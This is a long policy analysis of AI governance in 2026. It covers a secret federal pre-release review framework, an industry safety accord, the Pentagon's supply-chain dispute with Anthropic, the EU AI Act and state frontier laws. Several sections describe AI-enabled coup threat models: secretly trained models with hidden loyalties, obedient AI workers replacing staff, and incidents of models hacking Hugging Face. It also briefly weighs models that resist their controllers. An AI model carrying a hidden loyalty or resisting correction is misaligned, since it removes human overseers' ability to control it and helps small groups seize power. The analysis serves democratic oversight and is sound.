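### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The review framework was due by 1 August. In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic suggested edits to a draft, according to Politico. On 4 August, officials discussed the draft in Washington with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. That day, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important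 technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

Officials reportedly completed the framework soon afterwards. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. Dean Ball, who had proposed private certification in 2025, had already argued in June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the executive order had in practice created a compulsory approval system. He mainly complained that nobody knew how to get approval. He thought even the administration did not know what safety standards a developer would have to meet before releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

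The events of June largely support his view. For 18 days Anthropic needed an actual licence, at least for foreign users. There was no published standard it could have followed to prepare, and after the Amazon report it could not know how good a new filter had to be. De facto licensing also fairly describes the GPT-5.6 case, though the evidence there is less direct because OpenAI never tested whether it could refuse.

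Secrecy left other basic matters unclear. Conner asks in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (13 October 2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

- **Coverage.** The hacking tests and the threshold are classified, so a developer has to ask officials whether its model is covered. It cannot work this out from published figures, as it could with a compute threshold.
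- **Access.** If only some developers have the framework, the others may break its rules without knowing them.
- **Foreign governments.** Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch. If the framework forbids this, allies will have to rely on American officials' judgement of models that their own citizens use.

Secrecy also favours large firms. Three of the biggest developers could propose changes to the draft, while an uninvited start-up could not read it. Some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, and a White House official told Politico that many more than three firms were involved. But taking part is expensive even for those who are invited. A company with 30 employees could not keep experts in Washington, as OpenAI did, or promise dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for the government's tests, as Anthropic did.

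Members of Congress were also short of information. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" and asked for details.

### The September accord

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On 29 September the White House (2026) also published an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

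The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that he may allow the industry to create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a body of this kind for American stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers or expel them from the business, but its power comes from a statute that requires most firms to join. Without a statute, an AI version could punish only companies that had agreed to accept its penalties.

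The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

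These commitments are modest. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Companies also hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

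### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can also keep a developer's products out of its own systems if the developer resists it. In a separate dispute earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows officials to do this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

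The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

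The appeals ruling could affect far more than one company. Any developer that updates its models can influence how they behave, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep an off switch. The government could therefore make a similar argument against almost any developer it had a dispute with. A military customer has reason to worry that a supplier might switch off a system in wartime, but the Pentagon could buy from someone else or write continued access into the contract.

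The dispute also affects how voluntary the release reviews are. TechTarget suggested in June that participation might be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. A developer that has seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic has more reason to agree to a review, even if no official ever connects the two.

### The government's case

The administration has a reasonable case for acting without a statute, and its strongest argument is speed. Ordinary rulemaking can take most of a year. Within 60 days of the June order, the government had examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google had given it 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. The government held GPT-5.6 back for less than two weeks. After the partial clearance of Mythos, Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked diligently for two weeks to protect security while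 keeping America's lead in AI.

The danger was also real. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic admitted to three similar incidents involving its own models. Some secrecy makes sense, because if the NSA published its tests of models' hacking abilities, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the government most.

Officials also argue that cooperation works better than compulsion, because the companies understand their models better than any agency does. CAISI could question OpenAI's engineers directly, and Anthropic promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks. A developer facing a hostile regulator would probably volunteer less information.

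But these arguments do not justify all of the secrecy. The government could have kept its hacking tests classified and still published who makes the decision, how long it can take and what a developer can do about a mistake, none of which would help an attacker. Acting quickly does not require a private letter either, since a statute can provide for emergency orders, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does.

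The companies' cooperation is also weak evidence that they liked the system, since they could see the alternative. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Sacks, who had called Fable's release reckless, was arguing by the end of June that limiting access would damage America's position in the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Tech Policy Press sees a conflict between controlling access to dangerous AI abilities and spreading them through the market. The administration switched to controlling access in June after a year of promoting the market approach, which may be why companies found it so hard to predict.

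### The five tests

| Test | Order on Fable and Mythos | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Published general law | Fails: a private letter to one company | Fails: the framework is secret |
| Necessity and proportionality | Probably fails | Unclear: the delays were short, but the reasons are secret |
| Independent review | Mostly fails: export law limits court review | Fails: officially, there is no decision to appeal against |
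| No monitoring without specific grounds | Passes, narrowly | Passes |
| Fixed limit | Fails: it had no end date, and officials can reimpose it | Partly passes: 30 days for each model, but no end date for the system |

The order on Fable rested on a published statute, but Anthropic could not tell from the statute that offering a chatbot to foreigners might require a licence. Whether the order was necessary depends on evidence the government has not released. From what is known, officials could have taken a milder step by asking Anthropic to block the jailbreak within a few days, as it eventually did, and withdrawing the model only if that failed. Although the order was limited to foreigners, it was not mild, because American users lost access to Fable too.

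The order passes the test on monitoring only because Anthropic shut the models down. To obey it and keep serving Americans, the company would have had to demand proof of nationality from every user. Anthropic was already storing Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it has now promised to report malicious use to the government. A company may have good reasons to keep such records, but they would tempt officials who wanted to know what people ask a chatbot.

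Calling the release system voluntary makes it harder to review independently. A court can overturn an order, but it is unclear what it could do about a request that a company agreed to. The company has little reason to sue the officials who will examine its next model, and its customers may find it hard to show that the government, rather than the company, kept the model from them. A formal licence with a right of appeal would look stricter but would protect developers more.

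The administration could fix some of these failures itself by publishing the procedure and giving it an expiry date. A dependable right of appeal would probably require an act of Congress, because a president can withdraw an executive order at any time.

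## Could state control itself endanger democracy?

A government that can stop dangerous AI can also deny AI to its opponents or keep the best systems for itself. Laws and courts limit this power only while officials obey them. But if the state does not control AI, a few companies will, and people who worry about concentrated power disagree about whether state or company control is worse.

### The risk from whoever controls compute

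Supporters of a long pause often describe a choice between a large risk of catastrophe and a delay in AI's benefits. Critics reply that this leaves out the risk from the controls themselves. A body that could decide who uses the world's AI chips would have severe enforcement powers over something most businesses and public services may come to need. Its leaders could deny chips to political opponents, exempt their own projects and use the advantage to stay in power permanently. This is more likely where a government has already begun to ignore courts and weaken elections. The critics add that a permanent dictatorship could cause enough suffering to be worse than the catastrophe the controls were meant to prevent.

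The argument is about how severe the controls are, so people who make it can accept export controls and identity checks on large customers and still object to a system that tracks every chip and can switch it off.

It also makes the length of a pause important. Suppose that strict controls cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 4%, and that each year there is a chance *a* that someone uses them to seize permanent power. After *t* years, the total chance of a seizure is

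1 − (1 − *a*)ᵗ

If both outcomes are equally bad, the controls are worth having until this reaches 6%. That takes about twelve years in a healthy democracy where *a* is 0.5%, but three years in a weakened one where *a* is 2%. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the safety benefit comes all at once and that nobody could seize power through uncontrolled AI. If a longer pause made AI safer, or if uncontrolled companies also threatened democracy, the controls would be worth keeping for longer.

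### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor between a despotic state and a powerless one to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that does a wide range of mental work at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults. The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly help one more than the other. For example, industrialisation made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, which probably helped democracy.

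AGI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction. A state could use AI to watch every street camera and punish every minor offence. In 2022 Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Holding people to the same standard would seem draconian, because many laws are tolerable only when officials use some discretion. But AI could also help private groups hide money, create false identities or organise faster than the government, until the state could no longer enforce its laws.

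Bullock and colleagues describe three channels through which AGI could change government:

- **Decisions within agencies.** AI could replace officials who handle individual cases. This might make some decisions fairer. American tax software now selects many low-income workers for audit partly because their returns are simple enough for it to process, and better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI for abusing its power, and if many agencies used the same model, one fault could affect them all.
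- **The machinery of government.** Agencies could replace local staff with one central system. Unless its designers deliberately gave other people a say, very few people would control it. Bullock and colleagues think this may be the most important danger within government organisations.
- **Democratic input.** Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", AI models that predict how individual citizens would vote and might one day vote for them. These could let people influence many more decisions, but whoever chose the training data might distort the results. People might also stop taking part in politics themselves.

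An AI regulator could face the first two problems itself. If it has to judge new models within weeks, it will probably use AI to examine them, perhaps AI from a company it regulates. A hidden bias in that system could then affect every licence.

Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, better methods for explaining AI decisions and human oversight of automated agencies. They do not establish whether despotism or a powerless state is more likely, and their framework could explain either outcome. It is therefore more useful for finding weak points than for prediction, but it shows why limiting the state is not always enough to protect liberty.

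### Seizing power without much help

Even a dictator needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and officials told to spy on the public can question the instruction or carry it out slowly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, thinks AI could remove this check. In the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, published by Gultasli, he warns that developers could program AI workers for "complete obedience". A leader could then use them instead of people who might refuse.

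*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power:

- Leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone secretly trains a model to serve one person or group, and the government or army later adopts it.
- A small group has sole access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, designing weapons or planning a coup.

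Company executives or a head of government could do any of these. Davidson worries that a company might keep its best models for its own research instead of selling them. If those models improved the company's algorithms, progress could be very fast without any new data centres for outsiders to notice. He puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI, at around 50% within five years. A government, which already has an army and police, could then take over the company's systems.

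Safety rules could make the problem worse. If officials keep a model from the public because it is good at hacking, the people who still have access gain an advantage over everyone else. Davidson points out that whether a company or a government restricts access, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people end up controlling the technology.

The main weakness of the argument is that a coup still needs physical force. Software can't occupy a parliament or arrest judges, so a leader will need soldiers until robots can do this. AI is more immediately useful for a gradual takeover, in which a government watches its critics more closely and replaces uncooperative civil servants.

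Developers could also train models to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. But people often disagree about what is legal, and a model that resists its controllers is hard to correct if its judgement is bad. Governments may also not want such a model, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

### Licensing or a single state project?

Licensing lets the state stop a model, but a state that ran its own laboratory could also use the model for its own purposes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several, without assuming that the several would be unregulated.

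| Issue | Several regulated developers | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Companies may neglect safety to keep up, though they also compete to look responsible | No Western rivals, but China may speed up in response |
| Power | Rivals can expose abuses, and have to sell good models to keep customers | One organisation has the best models and close ties to the president |
| Theft of model weights | More security systems that could fail | More money for security, but a more tempting target |

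Forethought concludes that a single project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. A well-designed project could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could ban the project from political lobbying. But a government can reverse these policies, especially once the project has become extremely powerful. Competing companies have a more dependable reason to share their technology, since they lose business if they don't.

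This is a good argument for licensing over a state monopoly, provided that officials license more than one developer. If they approved only a favourite, licensing would create a monopoly too. The essay *ai centralization and the one ring*, which deliberately argues only one side, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers.

Other work from Forethought is more favourable to a government role. *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options, although concentration of power is one of its main reservations. *AGI and World Government* recommends that, if the first AGI project might grow into a world government, a coalition of democracies should lead it under an explicitly temporary arrangement. The member governments could check one another, which is an advantage over a purely American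 project. But the time limit would be hard to enforce if, by the time it expired, the project could overpower its members.

The state could also buy or accept shares in private developers. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part. A month later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) described a reported suggestion from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their equity.

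Public stakes in major companies divide people in unusual ways. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend such stakes and argue that critics overlook their civic benefits. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for embracing public stakes.

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the further problem that the government would regulate companies it partly owned. If blocking a dangerous model cut a developer's value by $100 billion, a 5% stake would lose $5 billion. Taxes already give the government an interest in every company's profits, but owning shares in only a few developers would give officials a reason to protect those developers from competitors. A fund whose managers had no contact with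 the regulator would reduce the conflict, though the president might influence both.

### Which safeguards would help?

If Congress lets a regulator refuse licences and cut off a company's chips, a president might want to use these powers to punish a critic, reward a friend or keep a powerful model for the government. Eight safeguards could make this harder.

Published criteria help prevent favouritism because a company that meets them can show that officials treated it unfairly. They don't help if they are as vague as the old encryption rules were.

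An independent regulator could refuse a president's request to approve a friend's model, provided the president cannot dismiss its leaders. In 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without citing any of the causes listed in the law. The three main AI bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. More independence would protect the regulator from the White House, but would also make it harder for voters to correct the regulator if it grew too close to the industry.

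Judicial review can stop officials from exceeding their powers or retaliating against a company for its speech. But courts are often too slow. The controls on Anthropic's Fable model ended before any court ruled on them. Judges are also reluctant to question national security claims, particularly when the evidence is secret. Congress could set a deadline for rulings and let lawyers with security clearance challenge the evidence on a developer's behalf.

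Expiry dates prevent emergency powers from becoming permanent by default, as the stopgap law on secret patents nearly did, but legislators may renew the powers out of habit. Equipment can also outlast the law that authorised it. If every AI chip has a remote off switch, the switch will still work after the government's right to use it has expired. Legislators would therefore need to specify who must destroy the codes that operate the switch, and who checks that they have done it.

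Legislative oversight can uncover abuses that the public isn't allowed to know about. Committees can question officials in private, and Congress can refuse to fund a programme. But if the president's party controls Congress, its members may choose not to investigate. Even members who want answers may lack the technical staff to understand them, or may not learn about a secret programme in time.

It would also help to separate the agency that tests models from the agencies that use them for spying or war. Otherwise, the testers might delay a model's release so that their own side could keep using it. The current review does not separate them, since the NSA's director decides which models it covers. Congress could give the testing to a civilian agency, but that agency would still need the NSA's expertise, and staff might informally pass on what they learned. A ban on using test copies for operations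 would be easier to enforce if an outside inspector could see their usage records.

When several developers compete, no single group has a monopoly on advanced models, and a rival's experts may notice if a model has a hidden loyalty. This safeguard is weaker if the developers all depend on the same officials for licences and contracts, because they might then compete to please the government. Having more developers also increases the pressure to race and creates more copies of dangerous weights to protect from theft.

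Protected whistleblowers could expose abuses that inspectors would not think to look for, such as an order to train a model to serve one politician. Much of this work may be classified, so employees need a legal way to report abuses to a judge or legislator with security clearance. Whistleblowers will also become rarer if AI does most of the work, because fewer people will see what is happening. Developers and agencies could log the instructions they give to AI systems in records that their leaders can't delete.

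These safeguards could easily fail together. A party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could rewrite the criteria, replace the regulator's leaders, extend the emergency powers and avoid awkward hearings. Courts and competing companies would be harder to remove quickly. It is therefore risky to centralise AI development first and rely on oversight to prevent abuse later.

### Is uncontrolled AI the greater danger?

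Some opponents of state control treat it as the main threat to freedom. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution leads to calls for sweeping political control, always in the name of goals such as safety or sharing wealth. His argument is a reason to examine such calls carefully, but not to reject them all, because democracies have licensed medicines and nuclear reactors for decades without becoming dictatorships.

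Others think that leaving AI alone would concentrate power faster. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to control. He has a point about accountability, since voters can't remove the head of an AI company. But nationalisation could concentrate power further, because it would transfer the companies' power to a government that already commands an army and police.

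For now, competition limits what any one company can do. But even closed models' 93-day lead over open-weight ones could matter much more if AI began to automate its own development. Davidson thinks AI might compress ten years of progress into one. At that speed, the same lead would equal about two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and competitors might never catch up. The leading company could gain enormous power before the public knew anything had changed.

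The most useful rules against a company gaining a dangerous lead in AI would make companies disclose what their unreleased models can do and how they use them. Congress and the public would then learn of such a lead without the government taking control of the models. Disclosure would not end the lead, however, and a company far enough ahead might ignore the law.

Another idea is to keep power balanced by giving everyone access to each new generation of AI. Each generation would have to be only slightly better than the last, so that whoever had it first could not overpower everyone else. Wide access would give criminals better tools too. Someone would also have to stop companies from advancing too quickly, probably by monitoring large data centres, so the plan would still need some of the controls that its supporters might fear in the hands of a state.

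## What binding limits have democracies passed, and what stands in the way?

In December 2026, neither the European Union nor any American state had a law that could stop a company from training a frontier model. The EU can have a dangerous model taken off its market. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. In polls, large majorities of Americans favour regulating AI, so a lack of public support does not explain why legislators have gone no further.

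### What the law forbids

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the EU's main AI law bans outright. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. All nine are uses of AI, so the bans don't limit which models a company can train.

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models. Every provider has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Houthoff. The Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and GPT-6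 Astra used about 94 times that amount.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows it to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

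The Act does well on most of the five tests for liberal measures. It is a published law, the Commission must hear the provider before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. The officials inspect companies, not private citizens. This is good evidence that a democracy can pass a binding limit on release without illiberal measures, though by December the Commission had held its new powers for only four months. The Act does much less to limit training. The Commission cannot halt a training run in Texas, and it has little power over a model that an American company keeps for its own research.

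| Law | Start date | Who has the heaviest duties | Strongest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Withdraw a model if the Commission asks |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Follow the safety plan they have published |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
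| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report a critical incident within 15 days, and the largest can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. Illinois's audit rule is the first of its kind in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

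One provision of SB 53 could limit training indirectly. It requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, so if a developer had promised to stop training at a certain level of danger, California could fine it for continuing. But the developer writes the promise and can change it as long as it publishes its reasons.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

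The limits that come closest to restricting compute have little to do with AI safety. New York's governor has paused state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, for up to a year, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. The pause restricts building, but it is poorly suited to limiting dangerous training. Existing data centres can operate as before, and smaller new ones are exempt. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a 49-megawatt site could hold about 35,000 of them, more than the 29,000 needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days.

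### Who pays for influence

Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a law would cost five AI developers $2 billion a year each and save the American public $20 billion. The public would gain twice as much as the companies lost, but each of 340 million people would gain only about $59. A company has a good reason to spend millions fighting the law, while few citizens have a reason to spend an afternoon defending it. (The figures are invented.)

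The 2026 elections partly fit this picture. AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Both sides also spent money on state elections, according to a report from Arizona (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood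 money into state elections*).

The campaign for regulation also had plenty of money. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of it went to elections. So even the campaign for regulation depended heavily on a company that regulators would oversee.

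The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent about $21 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York City. Public First spent considerably more to support him than Leading the Future spent to defeat him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation.

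Leading the Future did badly in November. It spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance observers told him that the PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

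Money therefore looks like a weaker explanation in late 2026 than it did a year earlier. It could still have effects that election results do not show. A state legislator who watched one network spend more than $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. The industry is also not united against regulation. Congress did not act even though Amodei said in September that AI companies must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

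### Preemption

People who agree that AI needs rules have disagreed about preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety standards in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision, after objections from Democrats, Republican governors and child-safety groups.

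The White House kept trying to block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) mentions that in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override the state laws it considered too burdensome.

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft that later became the FRONTIER Act, proposed federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the office of Lori Trahan, a sponsor, described the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible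 Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

A reasonable argument for the bargain is that a cyberattack by an AI model does not stop at a state border, and that several sets of rules for the same few companies waste effort that could go into safety. OpenAI made this case in its blueprint for a federal framework, published the same week. It proposed building on the duties that the three state laws share, then preempting state laws on the same frontier risks while leaving states free to regulate matters such as child protection and electricity. But the loss of state law is certain, while the benefit depends on a federal agency that barely exists. If Congress later underfunded that agency, the states could not step in until the three years were up.

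By December, the three main bills in Congress all left stronger state laws in force. That removes the safety groups' main objection, but also the preemption of state laws that much of the industry and many Republicans wanted in exchange for regulation. The separate Senate draft still included preemption. A sponsor who needs votes from both parties loses some supporters with or without preemption.

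### Regulators who know less than the companies

The Commission unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The EU had also been giving it more work. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, gave the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sole responsibility for systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

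Hiring more people would help, but competence-control theory suggests that it wouldn't fully solve the problem. According to the theory, governments rely on outside companies because they know more than officials do, which also makes them hard to control. If officials control them tightly, the companies become less effective or less willing to help. A government that relies on them therefore can't have as much of both competence and control as it would like.

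Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, use this idea to explain how the United States has managed the companies that develop autonomous weapons. They expect governments to choose among four approaches, depending on how fast technology is changing and how intense the rivalry between states is:

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
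| **Moderate technological change** | Joint projects with companies | The state builds its own expertise |
| **Strong technological change** | Voluntary guidelines | Binding rules, with inspections and penalties |

None of the four is satisfactory for long. Officials worry about what companies might do under voluntary guidelines, and about falling behind under strict rules. The theory predicts repeated reforms as governments become dissatisfied with each approach and try another. American policy on frontier models fits this fairly well. President Biden's reporting rules lasted only from 2023 to 2025, and in June 2026 the Trump administration went from a voluntary review to a compulsory licence for Anthropic in ten days.

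The theory was built for military technology, though, and Johansen and Kruck tested it on one country. It also doesn't easily explain why Congress has passed no binding rules. Technological change and rivalry with China are both strong now, which according to the table should lead to such rules.

OpenAI's blueprint suggests building expertise first. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would get permanent legal status, more money and faster hiring. Once it was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Building up staff before giving them new duties is sensible, but under this plan an understaffed agency would not hold up releases, so developers would have less reason to want it properly funded.

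### Laws that arrive late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models later. Enforcement of that chapter began more than five years after the proposal. If the largest training runs grew at their usual rate of 4.3-fold a year, they became more than 2,000 times as large in that time.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, come later still. The Digital Omnibus postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only bought itself time. The EU has nothing like American super PACs, so campaign money is not the only thing that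 delays AI rules.

American states have been quicker. California enacted SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. Congress tends to move quickly only after a crisis. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, cites the large bipartisan laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Senator Mark Warner said in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The attack on Hugging Face in July was evidently not serious enough to make Congress act. Waiting for a worse crisis raises Collingridge's dilemma again, and an emergency leaves little time to draft a law carefully.

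Governments can adopt AI quickly when they want to. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its staff to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. *The 30-Day problem*, an essay by Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, argues that democracies could regulate faster too, without giving up oversight. Legislators would set broad limits and let a standing body of experts make technical decisions within them, subject to audit. Enow also points out that slow deliberation often uncovers risks that a rushed process misses. Her proposal would let rules be updated faster, but the legislature still has to create the expert body, and Congress is stuck at that step.

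### Why majorities have not been enough

In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, about 80% wanted the government to prioritise keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted it to prioritise developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC headlined its results *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

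The Gallup result is more informative than the 91% because its question included a tradeoff. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban on superintelligence, so people who support them may want incompatible laws. But even Gallup did not ask whether people would give up anything specific, such as a chatbot they use every day or their pension fund's shares in Nvidia.

It also matters whether voters can decide the question directly. On the day of the midterms, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reported. Each measure dealt with a specific issue, and a majority was enough to win. The United States has no national referendum, and voters choosing a member of Congress must also consider taxes, abortion and immigration. If both main candidates say they support AI safety, as in the Bores race, voters can't use the election to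 decide what kind of law should be passed.

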